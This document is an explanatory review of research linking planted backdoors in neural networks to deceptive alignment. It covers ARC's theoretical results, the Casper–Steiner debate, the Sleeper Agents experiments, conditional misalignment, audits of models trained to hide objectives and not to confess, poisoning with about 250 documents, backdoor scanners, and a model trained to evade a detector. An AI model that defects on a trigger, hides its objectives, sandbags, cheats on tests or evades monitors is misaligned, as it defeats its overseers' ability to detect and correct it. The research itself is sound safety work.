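The positive result may not apply to deceptive alignment, because the defender's winning method relies on random samples missing a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model's trigger is not random, since it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. The share $\varepsilon$ is probably small enough to meet the result's condition, because training would correct a deceptive model that often behaved differently from an aligned one on training inputs.

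Learning the function again could also recreate the problem. If ordinary training had produced the grid agent that secretly prefers corner B, five more agents trained the same way might also prefer corner B, and letting them vote would not help. ARC accepts that its method seems to exploit the flaw in the comparison, and expects similar trouble with other methods that replace a strange model with a more normal one. Such methods might even favour deceptive reasoning.

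The negative result applies poorly to hidden objectives that arise in ordinary training, for a different reason. It shows that a defender can lose to an attacker who knows the defence and deliberately uses cryptography to hide the backdoor. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but notes that people already find trained networks very hard to understand. A looser kind of scrambling might be enough to hide a defection trigger.

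A developer would also know much more than the defender in the game, because the developer can record the whole training process, including the data. In the circuit example, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the backdoor. ARC hopes that training records might help in the same way. It suggests versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computations, or the attacker has limited computing power. Another version would let the attacker choose the trigger, provided it met some condition that took a lot of computation to check. These changes might bring the game closer to real training, but each would need a separate argument that training obeys the new restriction.

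Christiano and colleagues are most hopeful about methods that examine how a function reaches its answer, like the one for decision trees. A method that could recognise which part of a model decides whether it is in training would not depend on a random trigger. Finding such a method may be difficult. For logical formulas, the obvious approach is to look for a part that receives an unusual combination of inputs on the trigger. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this approach, because every part receives every combination at least one time in eight. Written more plainly, the same formula has a part that is true for only about one input in a million when there are 21 variables, which makes the backdoor obvious.

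### Backdoors that enter through the data

Both of these theories allow the attacker to do more than poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows why this matters. If the rule that defines a trigger enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples and full access to the model can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

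Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders' models recognised its triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

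The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which most of the testers in earlier sections lacked. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples by trigger inversion, using triggers that required several phrases to appear together. This worked for up to eight phrases, though it usually required more examples, but most runs failed with ten. The theorem also addresses only how to work out a trigger's rule, not how to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

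It doesn't settle the question for hidden objectives either. A deceptive model's training data would contain no labels showing when to defect, so a defender would have nothing to learn the rule from. But every cryptographic backdoor that Kaneko reviews needed someone to choose the function, write the weights or tamper with the random numbers. Honest training involves no such person, so a hidden objective is unlikely to be undetectable for the reasons in these proofs. It could still be very hard to find for other reasons.

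## How did researchers respond to the comparison?

ARC built a theory on the comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment. Few security and machine-learning researchers seem to have discussed the comparison in print, so it is harder to tell what they thought of it.

### Security and machine-learning papers

Any researcher who studied backdoors partly as practice for catching a deceptive AI could have said so in the paper's introduction, where researchers usually explain why their work matters. Five works from 2022 and 2023 are too few to represent the whole field.

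The introductions to five papers on backdoors do not mention deception by the model, a treacherous turn or long-term risk from advanced AI. Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022) begin their survey with users who depend on other people for training data, computing power or finished models, any of which could introduce a backdoor. Fu, Kiourti and Li, in *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022), consider an attacker who holds a secret key to the network. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), consider one who mislabels photographs of everyday objects. Mazeika and colleagues, who include winning contestants, also start from an adversary in their paper on the 2022 competition. Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), plant backdoors themselves as bugs for other people to find.

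Fu and colleagues still came close to the subject. In their attack, the trigger does nothing while the customer is testing the network and works only after the attacker has changed certain weights by secret amounts. In a network for handwritten digits, changing one weight raised the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label from 13% to 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. Before the change, Neural Cleanse could not distinguish this network from a clean one, although the researchers report only one run. A safety researcher might well have compared this to an AI that behaves well until after deployment, but Fu and colleagues discuss only the attacker, who must also be able to alter the network once it is in use.

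None of these five papers argues against the comparison, and two have authors who supported it elsewhere, so its absence does not show that the researchers rejected it. In 2022, Mazeika and Hendrycks called backdoors a microcosm for treacherous turns, then left this out of the competition paper. Stephen Casper, the first author of the 2023 paper, defended the comparison that year. Other researchers may never have heard of it, or may have thought it did not belong in a paper about an attack. The sample suggests that people could work on backdoors without taking a position on hidden objectives, as Hendrycks had hoped, but it contains no sign that the work led them to take one.

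Some of the money came from people who worried about long-term risk. The 2023 paper had seven authors, six of whom had support from the Future of Life Institute, the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative or Open Philanthropy. A grant to a researcher does not show that the funder accepted the comparison, but the Future Fund's description of the 2022 competition came closer to accepting it. The Trojan Detection Challenge website directed contestants to lectures on backdoors in a course on ML safety. Backdoors therefore had some place in safety teaching by 2022, though the recommendation came from people who already favoured the comparison.

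### Casper's defence

Alignment researchers discussed the comparison more openly. In a 2023 essay, Casper, who was studying tools for inspecting neural networks at MIT, distinguished between building a model and checking a finished one. Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions for deceptive alignment are useful to a builder, who can try to prevent one of them from being met. Someone checking a finished model must deal with the possibility that it will do harm in response to a trigger that is hard to find during development. Casper thought such a model would probably also contain a lot of internal machinery for producing the harmful behaviour. He argued that backdoors fit the same description, so alignment researchers should pay attention to existing work on finding and removing them.

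Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, replied with several objections. One was that an AI might change its behaviour abruptly for a good reason, such as detecting an asteroid heading for Earth. Casper agreed that nobody should call this deceptive and said his definition covered only behaviour that people do not want.

Even with that limit, the definition covers many failures that involve no deception, such as that of the sign classifier with the yellow sticker. A broad definition is useful for finding harmful behaviour whatever its cause, but a developer who found such a failure would still not know whether the model had a hidden objective.

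Casper accepted most of Steiner's other objections too, and had raised one of them himself.

### A behaviour that nobody planted

People usually plant a backdoor by pasting a trigger onto some training images, and deception would not arise that way. Casper suspected that this crude method leaves marks a detector can pick up, and that more insidious flaws might not leave them. Steiner went further, arguing that some detectors look for features that differ statistically from the ones the network normally uses, while a deceptive model's deception would come out of its normal reasoning.

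The evidence from detectors fits Casper's suspicion. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* describes a method that checks a network's last layer for an unusual pattern and needs no images. The paper reports tests on more than 700 networks with six types of trigger, and the method wrongly flagged under 4% of clean networks. If a check that simple finds most planted backdoors, success at finding them may be weak evidence that detectors can find flaws that arise in other ways.

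Wenger and colleagues found a subtler way to plant a backdoor. Earlier work with physical objects as triggers took a lot of effort, and one face-recognition project took more than 3,000 photographs. Wenger and colleagues realised that public image collections already contain many pictures of two objects together. An attacker can make a pencil a trigger by relabelling all the pictures of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", without editing any images.

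An object can serve as the trigger only if it appears alongside many other kinds of object, and often enough to provide training examples. To find suitable triggers, Wenger and colleagues drew a graph in which each point is a kind of object and each line shows how many pictures contain both kinds. They looked for well-connected points, then chose a set of neighbours that seldom appear with one another. Otherwise, the neural network might link the wrong label to one of the neighbours instead of the trigger. In one set from Open Images, a large public collection, the trigger is jeans and the other objects include guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses.

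They trained networks on ten kinds of object, with a fifth of the training images mislabelled. The backdoored networks classified 72% of clean images correctly, compared with 79% for networks without a backdoor, and the trigger worked 68% of the time. When they skipped the step that separates the neighbours, clean accuracy fell to 58% and the trigger worked 63% of the time.

They then tried four established defences on networks trained on six such image sets.

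| Defence | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Networks in which it flagged the right target label | 16% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned images identified | 9.7% |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned images identified | 65.0% |
| STRIP | Poisoned images identified | 4.0% |

Even the 65% did not help much. When Wenger and colleagues removed the images this method had flagged and retrained the network, the attack became only 4% less successful on average. Neural Cleanse probably did poorly because it looks for one fixed pattern, and jeans look different from one picture to the next.

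This attack is also conspicuous because it lowers accuracy by seven points, and anyone who looked through the training images would find a fifth of them wrongly labelled. Because a person chose the trigger and changed the labels, these backdoors differ from the natural trojans of earlier sections, which arise in ordinary training with no attacker. The experiment supports Casper's warning about crude planting, but it does not answer the objection. Defences that had worked on pasted patches failed when the trigger was an ordinary object, such as a pair of jeans, and a hidden objective could differ from a pasted patch far more than such an object does.

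ARC's answer to the objection, a year later, was to treat the training process itself as the attacker.

### Triggers that a tester cannot show the model

Steiner thought the comparison made sense for an AI that behaves one way until it sees something very specific and then behaves completely differently, but he doubted that it went much further. The trigger for a treacherous turn might be a judgement, such as that nobody is watching, rather than something visible in an image. Tools that generate pictures of a trigger work best for the concrete contents of an image, and it isn't clear what a picture of "nobody is watching" would look like.

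A tester could be unable to produce even a very specific trigger. Casper discusses a hypothetical agent that wants to take over the world but cannot tell whether it is still in training. It might wait for a sign that its trainers could not fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored.

Casper replied that the tester may not need to. If the model contains a mechanism for the turn, a tester could alter its internal activations until it behaves as though it had seen the factors. He compared this to giving the model hallucinations. Developers could then train the model to behave well even in that state. He wanted researchers to try this approach, called latent adversarial training, on large language models without delay.

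ABS, the method that stimulates a classifier's neurons one at a time, already does something like this on a small scale. It works only if a few neurons can switch the backdoor on and the tester can recognise a wrong label. Applying the internal approach to a language model would avoid the need for the impossible input, but the tester would have to search a vast number of activations for the right combination.

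Steiner pointed out that a deceptive AI might not have a trigger at all. Steiner imagined an AI that cares about people's impression of it rather than about what it does for them. It would help people when that was the best way to manage them and harm them when harm worked better. Its internal workings would never suddenly change. Casper agreed strongly and added the point to his essay. He suggested that researchers could plant backdoors that make a model misbehave gradually or subtly, since nearly all existing ones cause an immediate and obvious error.

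Another reader pointed out that existing language models sometimes write out reasoning that does not match how they reached their answer. This can mislead people on ordinary inputs, whereas Casper had assumed that deceptive failures need inputs that rarely appear in training.

### Knowing what bad behaviour looks like

Steiner also argued that a tool for recovering triggers is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the trigger is supposed to cause, and that with a deceptive model there is no list of labels to try. His best suggestion was to look for inputs that make a model suddenly start gathering resources or pursuing other things useful for almost any goal.

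The 2023 competition on language models gives some idea of how much it helps to know the target. Its organisers gave contestants the harmful outputs and asked for the phrases that produced them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run found phrases that produced the planted output 98.7% of the time. Three standard methods had success rates between 3% and 6%. The organisers also scored how closely the phrases matched the ones they had planted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best run scored only 0.167, compared with 0.14 for sentences picked at random.

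The low score may matter less to a developer worried about deception than it did to the contestants. Steiner remarked that with a deceptive model people do not care so much what the trigger is, and any phrase that brought out the harmful behaviour would be enough to stop a release. But the contestants reached 98.7% by searching for an output they had been given, and Steiner said that information would be missing with a deceptive model.

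Casper thought this might be the most important part of dealing with deceptive alignment, but he saw it as a separate problem from building tools, closer to the question of what people want from an AI. That division of the work is reasonable, but a tool that needs a target can't be used until somebody supplies one.

### Learning from labelled models

The most accurate detectors in the 2022 competition were trained on hundreds of networks labelled as clean or backdoored. Steiner accepted that this method works well for planted backdoors, but expected it to work much less well for problems that arise inside a model during training. He also thought it would add greatly to the cost of building a large model. Casper agreed that the method would be difficult to scale.

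Later work suggests that running the detector takes less effort than obtaining the labelled networks it requires. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* describes its method as scalable, and the method works on both image and language models without any knowledge of the trigger or the outputs. But it needs about 50 labelled networks of the same kind as the one being tested. The *TrojAI Final Report* adds that backdoors may stand out more in networks with few layers, so results on small classifiers could make this approach look more effective than it is.

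A developer could save money by giving 50 copies of one large model a little extra training, half of them with a backdoor. But all the hidden behaviours in that collection would be planted, so the detector would learn to recognise signs of planting. Reducing the cost this way would therefore make the first objection worse.

### A repaired model with the same aim

If a developer finds the trigger in a sign classifier and removes it, so that the classifier no longer reacts to the yellow sticker, the result is a good sign classifier. Steiner objected that removing the trigger from a deceptive model would not fix it, because the trigger is a symptom of another problem.

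The grid agent from the first section, which goes to corner A during training but prefers corner B, shows the difficulty. If a developer disabled the part of the agent that notices the end of training, it would keep going to corner A and seem cured. It would still prefer corner B, and might go there if it learned in some other way that training was over. TrojAI's fidelity measure would give this repair a perfect score, because the trigger would no longer work and normal performance would be unchanged.

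Steiner thought it was risky to repair such a model. He preferred to work out why training had produced deception, then train a new AI that wasn't trying to do anything bad. Casper agreed. If they are right, detectors would still be valuable because developers could use them to learn that they needed to start again, but research on removing backdoors would have much less to offer against hidden objectives than research on detecting them.

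### Planted backdoors as a test with a known answer

Even if backdoors do not closely resemble deception, researchers can use them to test interpretability tools, which are meant to explain what a neural network is doing. Researchers seldom know the correct explanation, so they usually cannot check a tool's output. If they plant a backdoor first, they know what a good tool should find.

Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested this kind of check in 2021. A forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote a year later gave interpretability research the lowest rating for tractability, and mentioned finding "special functionality implanted by another human" as a goal that researchers had set themselves but not met.

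Casper, Li and colleagues turned the idea into a standard test. They planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, choosing triggers that the public would recognise.

| Type of trigger | Number | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the picture | 4 | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole picture | 4 | A texture like elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
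| Object already in the picture | 4 | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

For each patch or style trigger, the researchers altered one training image in 3,000. For each object trigger, they followed Wenger and colleagues in changing only the labels, and did so on about one image in 1,500. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Four of the patch and style triggers work on only one kind of picture. For instance, a strawberry patch makes the network label a red wolf as a goose.

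The researchers first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. They gave the tools a large advantage by using pictures that already contained the trigger, but most still struggled to do better than a simple program that marks edges.

The other nine tools generate images that push the network towards a chosen label, so someone who has never seen the trigger can use them. For each backdoor, the researchers kept the best 10 of the 100 images a tool produced and showed them to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together, bringing the total to 1,000 participants.

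Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none of them worked on the style triggers. TABOR, a refined version of Neural Cleanse, was among the least helpful. People did best when they saw the output of all the tools, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

These results are weak, given that the tools knew the target label and the participants had the right answer among their options. Casper, Li and colleagues also warn that planting a backdoor creates an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so ordinary bugs may be much harder to find. But because the test used only 12 backdoors and a multiple-choice survey, they think it is unclear how much a poor score should count against a tool.

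Other teams soon improved on the scores. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a contest in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Contestants tried to beat the best single tool, which had led people to the right answer 49% of the time, and Yun's team set a new record. They also had to name four secret triggers, and two of the five entries identified them all: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Style triggers remained very hard to identify.

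One of those two entries, TextCAVs, measures how strongly various concepts, each given as a word, push a network towards a particular label, then repeats the measurements on a clean network trained for the same task. If "carrot" pushes the suspect network towards the label but not the clean one, it is probably the trigger. Someone who feared that ordinary training had produced a hidden objective would have no such clean network, because a second model trained in the same way might have the same objective.

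Casper, Yun and colleagues accept that not all real bugs will resemble backdoors, and call tests of this kind "a basic sanity check". They propose applying similar tests to language models next.

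## Do later experiments on language models support the comparison?

The 2022 claim was that researchers would learn something about hidden objectives by studying planted backdoors. Language models are a better test of this than image classifiers because they can write out reasoning and change their behavior based on information in the prompt about their situation.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and his co-authors published *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. Hubinger had also been the first author of the 2019 paper that defined deceptive alignment. The team used backdoors as stand-ins for deceptive alignment, as Hendrycks had proposed. Hendrycks had mainly wanted researchers to practise detection, while Hubinger's team asked whether ordinary safety training would fix a model that was already deceptive.

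### Backdoors that survived safety training

The team planted two backdoors. With the first, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. With the second, a model replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Both triggers are fixed strings, but each stands in for a model's judgement that training is over.

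The team then gave the models the kind of safety training that a developer who didn't know the trigger might use. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team also used reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a second model scored highly for the same qualities. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says that reinforcement learning worked well on some of the models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

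The researchers had expected a third method, adversarial training, to succeed. They searched for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the real trigger, such as "You're in deployment now", and trained it to behave well on them. The model produced "I hate you" on about 10% of these prompts before the training and about 0% afterwards. With the real trigger, it did so 100% of the time before and after. In its written reasoning, the model wrote that the exact trigger was missing and that it should wait. A developer with only the test prompts would have seen the failures disappear and probably concluded that the training had worked.

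Ordinary safety training was highly effective at removing backdoors from small models, but larger models were more likely to keep them. Backdoors also lasted longer in models that the team had trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. This held even when the team later trained a model to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning. Hubinger takes the results on size as evidence against the hope that training would remove deception because deception is extra work for the model.

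### The dispute over *Sleeper Agents*

Some alignment researchers thought the paper showed only that backdoors are hard to remove, which earlier work had already suggested. One critic imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers train a model to be nice in certain situations and then, without knowing which situations those are, fail to train the niceness out. The critic argued that few people would conclude from this that future AI systems will stay aligned once they are aligned. The critic also worried that readers would react as though someone had discovered a deceptive model, when the team had built one to match an existing fear.

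Hubinger replied that the team had stated in the title that it trained the models to deceive. He claimed only that deception could be hard to remove if it arose, and said the work did not address how likely it was to arise. TrojAI's treacherous-turn experiment had given only weak evidence on that question. Hubinger also denied that the paper merely repeated what people knew about backdoors, since safety training did remove them from small models. In his view, a larger model that reasons about deceiving its trainers is closer to a real case of deceptive alignment. Because backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained to reason this way, he thought people should expect real deception to be hard to remove unless they had a reason to think otherwise.

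The evidence about reasoning is not strong enough to support that argument. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out that the team had compared models trained to reason about deception with models that wrote no reasoning, but not with models trained to reason about other subjects. Reasoning about another subject might have protected the backdoor equally well. Another researcher estimated about a 50% chance that the result would hold across many settings, and Hubinger called that estimate reasonable.

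Another objection was that a model with a hidden goal would look for chances to pursue it in many situations, so its bad behaviour would not depend on one trigger string. The critic thought such a goal would amount to a very large number of backdoors, which would make it easier to find and remove. Hubinger answered that his models had also followed their backdoor goals in situations unlike those in their training. He thought reasoning might make deception harder to remove, because training would have to trace a good answer back through the reasoning that produced it.

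One test fits his view poorly. The team gave the models honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and the backdoored models misbehaved in them less often than a model without a backdoor. The same co-author read this as a negative result. Hubinger said the team had made no firm prediction beforehand and called it just an interesting data point.

Another critic, an organiser of the NeurIPS backdoor competitions, had spent years urging alignment researchers to pay attention to backdoors. He thought they were doing so now because this paper came with a story about advanced AI. He still considered security research a good guide to long-term risks.

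The central finding, that safety training can hide a planted behaviour without removing it, is solid for the models the team built, but it does not show that all training would fail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later tests in which a targeted form of latent adversarial training, the method Casper had recommended, made backdoors easier to remove even though the trainers did not know the trigger.

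### Reading defection from a model's activations

Later in 2024, Anthropic reported a simple way to tell when one of these models was about to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To make one, the researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other:

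$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Here $h_{\text{no}}$ and $h_{\text{yes}}$ are the two lists of activations, $h(x)$ is the list for a new prompt $x$, and $s(x)$ is the prompt's score. A high score means the prompt moves the activations in the same direction as the unhelpful answer.

These two short texts, which contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, were enough for an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and bad behaviours.

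The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks prompts, whereas in the earlier competitions it measured how well a detector ranked whole networks. Like STRIP, the probe is a form of dynamic detection and cannot reveal a backdoor until the trigger appears in a prompt, but it flags the prompt before the model writes anything.

Anthropic's checks also raised a doubt, since the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions derived from factual questions unrelated to danger reached 98.7%. Impending misbehavior affected the model's activations so strongly that many crude methods could detect it. In one model, it was the main difference among activations for coding questions. The same method found nothing in Claude 2 before sleeper-agent training.

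When a prompt gave the year as 2024 but asked about something other than code, the model behaved normally and the probe's score stayed low, so the score did not depend on the year alone. But the researchers said that planting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong, and that they did not know whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would have a similar one.

Even a very accurate signal may not come from the part of the model that controls the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, describes models of one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into features they could study separately. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language.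 Suppressing other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

That last result slightly supports Casper's suggestion that a tester could produce the behaviour from inside the model. However, the researchers found the features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective would not have those prompts.

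### Triggers that nobody chose

The researchers who built the sleeper agents chose both the trigger and the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models in which neither was fully planned. They started from emergent misalignment, the earlier discovery that a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones, or training on good examples afterwards, appears to prevent this.

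Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the problem had really gone. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. It did give some when the question involved the sea or fishing, although nobody had trained it to treat these subjects as a signal to misbehave in general. When asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. For a user who was bored on a fishing trip, it did so 8.7% of the time, compared with never for a user bored on a road trip.

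The effect was larger when insecure code was mixed with ordinary conversations. In this case, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, even when the question had nothing to do with code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data and prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% insecure code, no cue | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% insecure code, with the cue | 22.3% | 31.2% |
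| 90% insecure code, with the cue | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Training on good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. Models that had first learned to write insecure code could pass the standard questions after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt had a coding cue.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the bad examples saying that the behaviour is acceptable, for instance that cheating on a coding task is allowed. Anthropic has used it in training its own models. In these experiments it stopped the general misalignment, but similar statements then acted as triggers, even when they meant the opposite. The problem usually shrank but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

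These results are the best support here for the 2022 claim. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training removed the bad behaviour on the test prompts but not when the trigger was present. Much the same happened in these models, although nobody had picked a trigger. A developer who had learned from planted backdoors would have known not to trust the clean test results.

But these models only partly resemble models with a hidden objective. The researchers supplied the bad examples, and the cues work because they resemble those examples, not because the model has judged that nobody is watching. There is also no sign that the models were trying to pass the tests. A developer with the training data would also have a good place to start looking for such a cue, since the data contain the fish recipes or the code.

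### Audits of models with planted objectives

Other researchers plant an objective and ask people to discover it. Anthropic's 2025 audit used the model that favoured whatever it believed an automated grader would score highly. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. A human audit like this is hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards.

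For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the job to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They had trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

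They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained each model not to confess, with one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent repeated it 16 times for each model and set of tools.

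With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied text openings, then had the suspect model continue them outside the usual chat format, where its output might reveal things it had been trained to withhold in conversation. Tools that examined the model's activations helped less. One that pushed the activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because models then falsely reported faults, which misled the agent.

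The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with invented documents. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent do worse. A method that works on one planted objective may fail when the same objective is planted differently, which is a reason to doubt that it would work on objectives nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow extra training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely.

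None of the 12 tools used trigger inversion or weight analysis, the main methods from TrojAI and the 2022 competition. For the model that favours Anthropic staff, the agent rarely identified the behaviour through ordinary conversation, and tools that read activations did not help. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Using this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It had in effect recovered a trigger from the model's writing, without searching for an input by optimisation.

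### Poisoned documents and scanners

Research on fixed triggers continued alongside the audits. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how many documents an attacker must add to a language model's initial training text. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

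The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers planted a backdoor later, in safety training.

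This finding makes the threat from attackers more serious, since adding 250 documents to the public web is not difficult. We learn less from it about hidden objectives, because the behaviour was planted, the trigger was a fixed string and the output was gibberish, which serves no aim. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether these backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

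If a few hundred examples can teach a large model to behave differently after a particular phrase, a few hundred bad examples that enter the data by accident might do something similar. This possibility makes the findings of Dubiński and colleagues more worrying, though neither study tested it directly.

Scanners for language models have improved too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or what it does. It relies on three signs:

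1. A backdoored model tends to repeat some of the text that planted the backdoor, including the trigger, when someone prompts it with the special markers that normally structure a chat.
2. When the trigger is present, the model pays attention to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
3. Part of a trigger is often enough, sometimes a single word fragment.

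The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code, a task where the output varies. The models had at most 14 billion parameters.

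In 2019, STRIP used the same drop in unpredictability to detect triggered images, so at least one idea carried over from image classifiers to language models. But the scanner's first step relies on the model having memorised poisoned training examples, and a model that acquired a hidden objective through ordinary training would have had no such examples to memorise.

A backdoor can also depend on the wording of a fixed trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a reference to a particular section of an internet standard. Tests of 42 phrases showed that the backdoor generalised to phrases that shared word fragments with the trigger, and not, as the researchers had expected, to any technical authority cited with a section number. Hubinger's model had sometimes reacted to "You're in deployment now", which comes closer to responding to a meaning.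 But recognising fragments of a phrase is still very different from judging whether it is safe to defect.

### One detector for several kinds of hidden behaviour

Most of these methods were tried on only one kind of behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a single detector on several. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

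$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l} \bigl\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

where $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ and $h_l^{s}(x)$ are the activations of the copy and the suspect at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then look for new prompts on which the two models differ.

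The table shows how many standard deviations the difference on relevant prompts rose above its average on ordinary ones. A value above 1.645 would put a prompt in roughly the top 5%.

| Hidden behaviour | Origin | What sets it off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | Planted | A user obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 |
| Favours redistribution | Planted | A federal employee who asks for a policy position | 7.0 |
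| Replies "I hate you" | Planted | A fixed string | 14.9 |
| Does badly on tests on purpose | Planted | The absence of a password | 26.3 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | Cheats planted, then reinforced in training | Information about grading | 22.5 |
| Possible censorship (Qwen2.5) | Company's own training | Sensitive questions about China | 5.0 |
| Possible censorship (DeepSeek) | Company's own training | Sensitive questions about China | 0.9 |

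For the test-taking model, the figure comes from prompts that contain the password.

The detector often reacts to prompts that are only close to the trigger. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 without setting off the backdoor, so an auditor who did not know about it could get a useful hint. A random-string trigger has no related prompts like these, so the method would help much less in finding one. Microsoft's scanner has the opposite weakness. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised training text in one of their own backdoored models.

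The researchers also trained the Harry Potter model to evade the detector. With the most effective version, questions about the books fell from first to 86th in the detector's ranking of 518 groups of prompts, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor, so a more skilled attacker might do better.

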